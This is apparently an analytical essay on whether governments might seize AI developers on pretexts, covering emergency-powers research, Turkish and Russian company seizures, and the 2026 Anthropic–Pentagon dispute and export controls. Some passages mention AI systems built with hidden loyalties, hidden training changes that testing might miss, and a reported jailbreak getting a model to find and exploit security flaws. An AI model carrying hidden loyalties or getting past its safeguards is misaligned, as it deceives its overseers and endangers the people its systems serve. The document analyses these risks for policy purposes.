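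But an AI developer is harder to take over successfully than an oil field, because oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, while a seized model soon becomes outdated if the engineers leave. A government that took over a developer could also face a problem like the shah's trouble with sales, if foreign suppliers refused to sell it the chips to train the next model.

Seizing an AI developer would also be harder to justify politically than many of the oil nationalizations, which took place in developing countries against foreign companies and which leaders could present as a defense of the nation. The US government would be seizing an American company with American shareholders, employees and customers, many of whom vote. A finding that the company's model was dangerous could provide the justification it needed.

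Mahdavi's distinction between owning a company and running it also applies to AI developers. A stake like the one the US government took in Intel is closer to Congo's tax collector than to Saudi Arabia's oil company, and would do little to help a leader in trouble stay in power.

### Is a private owner any safer?

The company could be a threat as well as the government. A chief executive with the world's most capable AI would have enormous power, and nobody elected him. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a company's leaders could plant hidden loyalties in systems they sell to an army, or keep the best capabilities for themselves. Voters can remove a government, and legislators can summon its officials and cut their budget, but they can't do much about a founder who controls most of his company's votes.

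Some people in the industry sympathize with this view. According to the news site Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that he didn't know and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defense contractor Palantir, predicted more bluntly that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and also turned its back on the military would be nationalized. Neither remark shows that a public project would be safer, since Altman was giving an opinion about who should build AGI and Karp was warning his peers.

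On the American left, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He argues that a handful of untrustworthy "oligarchs" hold a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should take it from them without compensation. He sees this as a question of whether the people or the companies are sovereign.

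Ackerman's case against the owners is stronger than his plan for what follows. He would use the Defense Production Act, but the Act lost its requisition power long ago, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A bigger problem is that the president and his appointees, not "the people," would run the seized companies day to day, and Ackerman himself complains that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. If AI is as dangerous a weapon as he believes, it matters a great deal who controls it after the next election and whether that election is fair.

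A public project could have better safeguards than an ordinary seizure. Its founding law could divide control among several bodies, keep its models available to courts and opposition parties, and limit what the government may do with them. A president who seized a company in an emergency would have little reason to create such safeguards. Altman's remark fits planned "public control" better than a sudden seizure.

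Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses the related question of whether Western countries should merge their efforts into a single project or keep several. Merging would make Western developers less tempted to cut corners to beat each other, although competition can also push companies to look safer than their rivals. It might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling computers, or it might provoke China to centralize and speed up. A single project could have better security, but it would attract more determined thieves.

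The comparison is less even on power, where a single project looks riskier than several competing ones. No competing company would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, so it would be easier to build a hidden loyalty into the project's models. The project could also keep its best models to itself, because no rival would be forcing it to sell them. And it would be closer to the government, if only because several developers would have to share the president's attention.

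Forethought considers ways to soften this, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access. It objects that a project that already had huge power could abandon these policies, whereas a private company that stops selling good products loses customers to competitors. Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is and warns against being confident that centralizing would be good.

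A private monopoly would have many of the same faults as a single public project, so the argument doesn't strictly compare state and private control. Seizing one developer would also leave its competitors in business. The concern applies fully if the government stops them too, which it could do with containment orders justified by the same kind of finding. In a later discussion of its work on international projects, Forethought also considers a US-led coalition of countries as an alternative to control by one government or by private companies.

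In the R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer rejects state control in every form, from outright ownership to minority stakes and profit-sharing. Much of his case is economic. He expects officials to pick which companies succeed, companies to court politicians instead of customers, and America to lose the openness that made its technology industry successful. He points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the late 1970s, found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. These are good reasons to expect a state-run developer to be slow and wasteful, but it could still help a president spy on his opponents.

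Thierer notes that the Trump administration has already used its special rights over US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar rights over an AI company, officials could pressure it over its models' output. Thierer also describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. That example partly weakens his case against government ownership, because private ownership did not protect the broadcasters from pressure. The R Street Institute prefers broad taxes and general regulations to government ownership, but hostile officials can misuse regulations too.

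Whether the state or a private owner is the greater danger depends on what each already has. A government has police, prosecutors and an army, and a developer has the models. Today each needs the other's consent for the most dangerous uses, which is why Anthropic's refusal in 2026 mattered. A seizure would give the government both. A company could gain similar power by building hidden loyalty to itself into the systems it sells to the army, but it would have to deceive the government's testers for a long time, while a president with a legal pretext could act openly. Private control looks safer if several developers compete and the government buys from more than one of them. That advantage shrinks if one company pulls far ahead, and a public project with divided control might then be the better choice.

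## How often have governments misused emergencies to take companies?

No study appears to have listed emergency takeovers of companies across countries and identified which were pretextual, so anyone judging the risk has to rely on related evidence. Researchers have good statistics on how emergencies affect democracy and on how often governments break their own emergency rules, and journalists have documented several seizures that look abusive.

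### Emergencies and democratic decline

A state of emergency gives a government extra powers for a limited time, usually at the expense of the legislature, the courts and individual rights. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 4 in 100 democracies would erode in a given year without an emergency (an invented number), 7 in 100 would erode with one.

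An earlier version of the research put the figure at 59%. The two researchers explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which surveys more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which a democracy substantially eroded or broke down. They matched these cases to records of emergency declarations and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

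It is hard to tell how much of this decline the emergencies caused. An armed uprising could lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage the democracy directly. A president who already planned to dismantle the constitution might use an emergency to do it, but could have done it without one. Controlling for income and inequality doesn't solve either problem.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* helps a little because it separates emergencies by cause. In consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared after man-made domestic events, but not with those declared after natural disasters. Emergency powers alone don't seem to be enough to cause decline. Either the turmoil also contributes, or leaders find the powers easier to misuse when they have an enemy to blame. An AI emergency would usually be man-made, and leaders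 would have a company to blame.

### Disasters, deaths and broken rules

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, addressed the problem of cause and effect by studying natural disasters, which a government cannot stage. Their data contain 1,511 observations from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power the executive gains in an emergency, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or expropriate property.

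After allowing for the number of people affected, national income and other factors, the researchers found that disasters killed more people where the executive had more of these powers. If the powers helped governments respond, there should have been fewer deaths. By their main estimate, a country at the top of the scale would have a bit more than twice as many deaths as one at the bottom. Most countries' scores are much closer together, and a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 16% more deaths.

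According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. It also found that where the constitution gives the executive more emergency powers, larger disasters were followed by more regulation and government spending.

This is weaker evidence about company seizures than it first appears. When the researchers tested each power separately, the suspension of rights drove the result. The estimate for their combined measure of expropriation and censorship was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results also didn't depend on whether a government had actually declared an emergency, which is odd if the misuse of emergency powers explains the deaths. The researchers checked whether disaster-prone countries write more permissive constitutions and found no sign of it. But countries with permissive constitutions may also have worse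 governments in ways the study did not measure.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. A 2024 book chapter with the same title explains that a government can break its own emergency rules by declaring an emergency unlawfully, violating the constitution during it, or extending it for too long.

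That 13% is not an estimate of how many emergencies are pretextual, because a government can miss a deadline during a real flood, and a president can follow every rule while using an emergency to ruin a rival. The conditions that made unlawful emergencies more likely are more useful to know than the total. They were more likely in autocracies, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found them more likely in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for declaring one. This is a reason to be wary of a capability trigger with a long list of qualifying incidents.

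Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful Covid emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. One possible reason is that stricter rules are easier to break. If so, a country may have few recorded violations just because its rules are weak.

### Turkey: Koza İpek and the companies that followed

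Koza İpek Holding was a large Turkish conglomerate that owned a gold-mining company, the newspapers *Bugün* and *Millet*, and the television channels Bugün TV and Kanaltürk. It had links to the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, a former ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan that had become his enemy. On October 26, 2015, a court placed the conglomerate under trustees at the request of prosecutors, who were investigating it for financing terrorism. The trustees took over the next day. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2015) noted that the takeover came just before a crucial parliamentary election on November 1.

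Turkey was not under a state of emergency when a court appointed trustees to run Koza-İpek Holding's companies. The court used Article 133 of the Criminal Procedure Code, an ordinary law that lets a judge appoint trustees to a company suspected of involvement in certain crimes. It said trustees with full control were necessary "to prevent crime and to protect evidence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *State fund 'takes control of Koza-İpek Holding’s 18 companies'*. Freedom House objected in *Turkey Seizes Media Outlets Critical of Government* (2015) that the government had not presented credible evidence of wrongdoing.

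The choice of trustees is harder to explain as crime prevention. They reportedly came from Turkuvaz, a media group that supported Erdoğan's party (Denti, 2015, *Turkish judiciary seizes major media group*). The new managers fired dozens of people, the television channels went off the air, and the newspapers lost most of their readers. In early 2016 the trustees closed the outlets, citing losses. If the aim was to stop money from reaching terrorists, the court could have frozen accounts or appointed accountants to approve payments, without giving a competitor's staff control of the newsrooms.

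In July 2016, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup in which about 250 people died. The government blamed the Gülen movement, which denied involvement, and declared a state of emergency. A decree of September 1 let judges transfer the powers of existing trustees to the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (TMSF), a state body that usually insured bank deposits and dealt with failed banks. Daily Sabah (2016), which belongs to Turkuvaz, reported that the state had nationalized five of the Koza İpek group's media and advertising companies and that trustees had been running another 22 companies in the group. Hürriyet Daily News put the number of companies that passed to the fund at 18, with a reported value of $10 billion.

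Al-Monitor (2016) reported that the fund had 252 companies by October 4. A month later it had 500, according to Daily Sabah's *Number of FETÖ-affiliated companies transferred to state body reaches 500* (2016). The total eventually passed 1,100, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Koza-İpek Holding, affiliates seized over Gülen links transferred to sovereign wealth fund*. The center is critical of the government, but its figure fits the growth reported in the pro-government press. Most of the companies, including the furniture maker Boydak and the plastics maker Naksan, had nothing to do with the media.

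The security grounds could be specific. The Turkish Constitutional Court describes a case in which prosecutors sought a trustee for a company with hangars at Istanbul's Atatürk Airport. They cited its alleged links to the Gülen movement and inspection reports that its building layout broke airport rules and let people and goods move around uncontrolled. The second ground resembles a capability finding, since inspectors can check it and it may well have been true. But the company could have fixed the layout without losing control of its business.

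The fund planned to sell the healthy companies, liquidate the rest, and hold the proceeds until the owners' trials ended. Acquitted owners would get the money but not their companies. If a court convicted the owners and ordered confiscation, the money would go to the Treasury. Koza İpek's owners got neither the money nor their companies back, and the group later passed to Turkey's sovereign wealth fund.

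Its co-founder, Hamdi Akın İpek, applied to the Constitutional Court in 2015. The court ruled on May 24, 2018, more than two years after the newspapers closed. It found no violation of his right to property, according to the Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release Concerning the Judgment Finding No Violation* (2018). The court's database lists the case under "temporary legal protection measures". The judges rejected his free-expression complaint because he had not first used other legal remedies.

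Turkey's state of emergency ended in July 2018, but trusteeships over companies continued. *Trusteeship in Turkish Corporate Law*, a guide from the Turkish law firm Bıçak Hukuk, describes trusteeships over groups of dozens or even hundreds of companies and gives the 2025 takeover of Can Holding as an example. Removing emergency powers would not have prevented the first seizure or the most recent one, because ordinary criminal procedure was enough for both.

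### Russia: Danone and Carlsberg

Russia gave a different reason for its seizures. On April 25, 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 302, which let the state put the property of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. The decree described this as a response to foreign governments that had taken or threatened Russian property, and to threats to Russia's national, economic or other security. The Kremlin's spokesman said the assets could serve as a compensation fund. Putin first applied the decree to the Russian power subsidiaries of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper.

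On July 16, 2023, Vladimir Putin added the Russian businesses of Danone, a French food company, and Carlsberg, a Danish brewer, to the list of foreign-owned businesses under temporary state control. Nobody claimed that either company's products were dangerous. Both companies had been trying to leave Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Carlsberg had announced a deal to sell its Russian brewer, Baltika, about three weeks earlier. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that someone in power cared who would get the brewery.

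Russia's federal property agency took control of Danone's and Carlsberg's shares in their Russian businesses. The two companies remained the legal owners but could no longer run the businesses. Yakub Zakriev, a Chechen official and a relative of the region's leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, became head of Danone's Russian company. Taimuraz Bolloev, who had known Putin for a long time, returned to run Carlsberg's Russian brewer, Baltika, which he had led years earlier.

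Temporary management ended when the original owners sold. Putin lifted it from Danone's Russian business in March 2024, and Danone sold the business to a Russian dairy firm two months later for about 17.7 billion rubles, then roughly $190 million. Carlsberg, whose chief executive had said Russia stole its business, sold its Russian subsidiary, Baltika, in December 2024 for about $320 million to a company owned by two Baltika employees. Neither Danone nor Carlsberg resumed running its Russian business. But Russia was already forcing departing Western companies to sell at steep discounts, so the seizures caused only part of their losses.

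### What the seizures had in common

The grounds in both countries were difficult for a company to disprove or fix. Koza İpek could dispute its alleged links to terrorism, but only while someone else ran the company. Danone could not change French foreign policy. A developer accused of crossing a capability threshold would be in a better position if the law let it see the test, repeat it and fix the problem before losing control of the company. It might not have that advantage if the law used a definition as loose as the AI Kill Switch Act's "loss-of-control scenario".

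Both governments also called their control temporary. This makes a takeover easier to defend, because the owner formally keeps the shares and a court can treat the takeover as an interim measure. But the most important changes can happen in the first week. A newspaper that reopens after an election can no longer cover the campaign, and a government could copy a developer's model weights in an afternoon. Time limits are still useful, but many countries don't have them. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that in 2017 only about 36% of the constitutions surveyed limited emergencies to a set period and required legislative approval to extend them.

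Who appointed the managers mattered more than who formally owned the company, as Mahdavi's work on oil would suggest. The Turkish trustees could replace editors without owning any shares, and Russia appointed its own managers while the foreign owners kept legal title. Judicial review came too late to save Koza İpek's newspapers, and it made no practical difference in Russia, where the president decided when temporary management would end.

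### Why these cases do not give a rate

Turkey and Russia are useful examples because their seizures look abusive, but that also makes them a poor sample. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* has the same problem. It describes a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey that found a clear link between states of emergency and faster democratic erosion, but a researcher would expect to find such a link in those countries. The Turkish and Russian governments could also control their courts more easily than the American government can.

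Legitimate takeovers can share some of the same features. In September 2022 Germany put the local subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, under a temporary trusteeship. Rosneft kept legal ownership, but a German regulator took control, and the government repeatedly renewed the arrangement. Germany's stated reason was narrower, though. The subsidiaries supplied important refineries, and business partners were refusing to deal with a Russian state company. A federal court heard Rosneft's challenge and upheld the takeover within six months, though Rosneft still called it unlawful. A temporary label and state-appointed managers are therefore weak signs of pretext on their own, while a specific reason and a prompt hearing are better evidence of good faith.

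Even emergencies are hard to count. The Recursive, a news site, notes that no single perfect global dataset exists because countries define and publish emergencies differently. Counting pretextual seizures would also require judging motives, and people would disagree about cases such as the American steel seizure of 1952, the breakup of the Russian oil company Yukos and the Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Such a count would miss companies that sold or changed their policies because they expected a seizure.

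The rate would also depend on which takeovers the researcher included. American regulators closed about 500 failing banks between 2008 and 2014, usually with little dispute over their motives, and including such cases would make pretext look very rare. The rate would probably be much higher if the researcher counted only companies that had angered the government or owned something it badly wanted. A leading AI developer could easily be such a company, so the good record of bank takeovers is only modestly reassuring.

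## What did the disputes of 2026 show?

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March, it tried to shut the company out of federal work after a dispute over contract terms. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because of one model's reported capabilities. The first dispute is much better documented because it led to two lawsuits in which the government had to give its reasons.

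### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a good working relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public product. They could use it for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

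These two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails about them for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI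 contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic was now resisting a general policy.

The dispute worsened when the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, but some officials now doubted that they could rely on Claude.

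Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

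The second threat undercut the first. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a military has reason to consider both if it depends on a supplier it distrusts. But at the meeting, Hegseth said that he had many other vendors and that none of them would ever have a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say there that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

The threat to compel service was the closest the government came to a seizure. The Act probably would not have allowed it, and Hegseth never carried out the threat. One likely reason is that OpenAI offered an alternative, announcing its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A government would be more tempted to compel a developer that no rival could replace.

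If Anthropic had signed before the deadline, the Pentagon would have gained unrestricted use of Claude through what looked like an ordinary contract. But a company that signs under threat of heavy losses has not consented freely. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

### The announcements came before the findings

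Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and the boycott by military contractors. Agencies, including the one that oversees housing finance, began dropping Claude that day.

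The official analysis came after the announcements. Michael wrote his memo one business day later, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two notices the next day because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a broader procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Under FASCSA, Hegseth also declared an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

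With a capability trigger, the finding is supposed to come before the government acts. In this dispute, officials announced what they would do and then assembled the finding over a weekend. The Pentagon's rules for section 3252 required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. He said a reorganization had given his office the job. Even if that is right, he was judging whether Anthropic was a threat while trying to get it to sign a contract.

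### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued on March 9 in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears FASCSA challenges directly. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. The administration then removed the labels, according to PBS. On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the FASCSA order while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

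Lin gave her full ruling on August 27. The government's best defense against the charge of retaliation was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the idea of a supply chain label first came up after the quarrel reached the press. She also noted that Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Finally, the government's lawyers now argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, and Lin pointed out that accepting the clause would not have removed that danger.

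The government also asked why it would have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public if the dispute was about speech. Lin thought there were two efforts, one to reach a deal and another to make a public example of the company. This is plausible, but the continued talks are weak evidence of retaliation, because breaking them off would have looked like retaliation too. The memo's complaints about the press are much stronger evidence. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

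Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress wrote into section 3252. The law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which alternatives he had considered. He said there were none, and sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court had let an agency confirm a policy it already favored, but that agency had taken six weeks to reconsider. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary as well as retaliatory, and that its stated reasons appeared pretextual.

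Lin ruled that the government should have told Anthropic the grounds and heard its reply before acting. In that reply, the company could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off in mid-operation. She saw no emergency that justified skipping this step. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to deploy it, so the government had time to hold a hearing on any worry about future versions.

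Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from another company. Courts will rarely force the government to keep buying from a company, even when they stop it from punishing that company.

### The government's operational argument

The government has a stronger argument than its paperwork suggests. A military has to know what its equipment will do, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. A commander cannot settle a refusal with the manufacturer during an attack. The majority of the Washington court feared that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

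The Pentagon could point to some evidence. Claude had refused requests from government users, and Anthropic had raised questions about a real operation. Michael also swore that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed for exceptions, but a military planner would see it as having to ask a software company for permission during a battle.

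Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has deployed it, but it could make a hidden change while training the next version, which the Pentagon would also want. Testing might not reveal that change. The Pentagon tests models by prompting them and judging their responses, and that kind of access was not enough for the team that failed in the auditing experiment described earlier.

None of this requires Anthropic to be malicious. An honest supplier with firm principles could give a general more trouble than a greedy supplier would, because the general cannot win over the honest one with a bigger contract. Voters can, at least in theory, hold a president responsible for how the country fights, but they have no way to hold Amodei responsible.

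This is a good argument for keeping Claude out of weapons systems. It does not explain why a mortgage agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army should stop buying from Anthropic. The supporting evidence is also weaker than the argument itself. The government's lawyers kept citing refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is understandable, since replacing software takes time, but it makes the claimed urgency harder to believe.

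### Why the Washington court disagreed

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a security risk.

Much of the disagreement with Lin comes from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. FASCSA has a similar list, but it applies to "any person" and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Katsas took "manipulate" to mean something like "arrange, operate, or control", which a person can do for good reasons. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates its own product. The opinion, as quoted by RedState,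 called the risk that it would do so a "certainty" and found no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The judges could therefore accept that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and still rule against Anthropic, because FASCSA did not require one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

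The dissent seems more persuasive, mainly because the majority's definition seems to cover almost any software company. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying. The service could count as a supply chain risk because that ability could "deny" the government access. An official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would do, but the majority did not apply those limits strictly. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. A capability statute with a definition this broad would have the same weakness, because a developer could lose even after proving that its intentions were good and its safeguards lawful.

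The wording of the statutes cannot explain why the courts differed on retaliation. Katsas relied on the company's history with the Pentagon. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same negotiations, though she was also judging broader measures.

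The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The majority thought that prompt notice and a chance to object afterward were enough, given the need to act quickly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as excusing procedural failures because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Judges often overlook errors that made no difference. But this version of the rule rewards officials for making up their minds in advance, because a hearing is then less likely to change the decision. An official who seized a developer on a pretext would, almost by definition, have decided in advance.

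Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, either before the same three judges or en banc (before all its active judges). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

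In California, Lin made her order permanent, and nothing further had happened in that case when National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* was published. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's order blocks the president's wider ban and the boycott. Anthropic won about as much as it could have hoped for against those punitive measures, but the officials who announced the decision before they had an analysis still have a valid order against the company.

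### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls of June 2026 come closer to a capability trigger, because the government acted on a claim about what a model could do. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but they led Anthropic to cut off everyone's access. The reported reason for the controls was that Amazon researchers could make Fable 5 find and exploit security flaws despite its safeguards. This is Anthropic's side of the story, as reported by Roll Call.

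Export law can apply to a service that Americans use at home because, under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. If the department took that route in June, it did not have to publish its evidence or invite comments first. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the law under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but it probably could not have argued that the controls were arbitrary, which was one of the arguments it won in California.

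The evidence was unusual for a capability finding. By this account, the testers worked for Amazon, which had mixed interests. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, but it also develops its own models. The testers reportedly showed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, which doesn't establish that the model was more dangerous than its rivals. A competitor's model might have been just as skilled at hacking and had weaker safeguards.

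An outsider judging whether the response was justified would want to know how often the method worked, how serious the flaws were, and whether other developers' models would have done the same. The reported evidence concerned Fable 5, but the controls also covered Mythos 5. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if the same method worked on both models, but otherwise needs a separate explanation.

No statute set a threshold that Fable 5 had to cross. Officials heard about a worrying test and used a general power over exports. This let them move quickly, which would matter a great deal if criminals were about to use the same method. But it also left Anthropic without a published standard for what it had to fix, and left others without one for judging whether the department would treat another company the same way.

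The controls were gone by the end of the month. Anthropic might have repaired the safeguards, which would make the episode a fairly good example of emergency regulation. Officials might have decided that the report was less alarming than they first thought, which would make the controls an honest mistake that the government corrected. They might also have found that the harm of cutting off every customer outweighed the risk. A company that loses its newest products for weeks may also agree to things it would otherwise refuse, so it would matter whether the department got anything in return for lifting the controls.

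The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic and the government were still fighting in court and both had filed further briefs in the Washington case on June 4. But the controls, which the government quickly lifted, gave it no copy of the models and no right to use them. An official looking for an excuse to take over Anthropic would have gained little from them, except perhaps leverage.

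The government did not take Anthropic's weights, shares or board seats in either episode. The supply chain dispute was about a contract. Hegseth wanted Claude because it was capable, but nobody involved claimed that it had crossed a capability threshold. The June controls rested on a capability claim, but they only restricted access. In a pretextual seizure, officials would use a finding like the one in June to get what Hegseth had demanded in February.

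## How easily can a capability measurement be bent?

The finding behind the June controls was very informal. Anthropic said officials gave it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), meaning a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A formal test would have given the company something to check and dispute. But every test score depends on choices, and an official who wanted a particular result could often get it by making different choices, without falsifying anything.

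### From a test to a finding

Suppose a law gives a minister new powers over any model that can "carry out serious cyberattacks". Someone has to turn that phrase into a test, run it and decide whether the model passed.

Testers first choose the tasks, and that choice can change the result. A model might nearly always break into a practice website but never into a bank's defended network, though both are hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that AI companies' own thresholds often leave unclear whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between developers. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard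 sets of test tasks), including one it had built itself. Nothing suggests that it picked them to get that answer, but other benchmarks could have produced a different gap.

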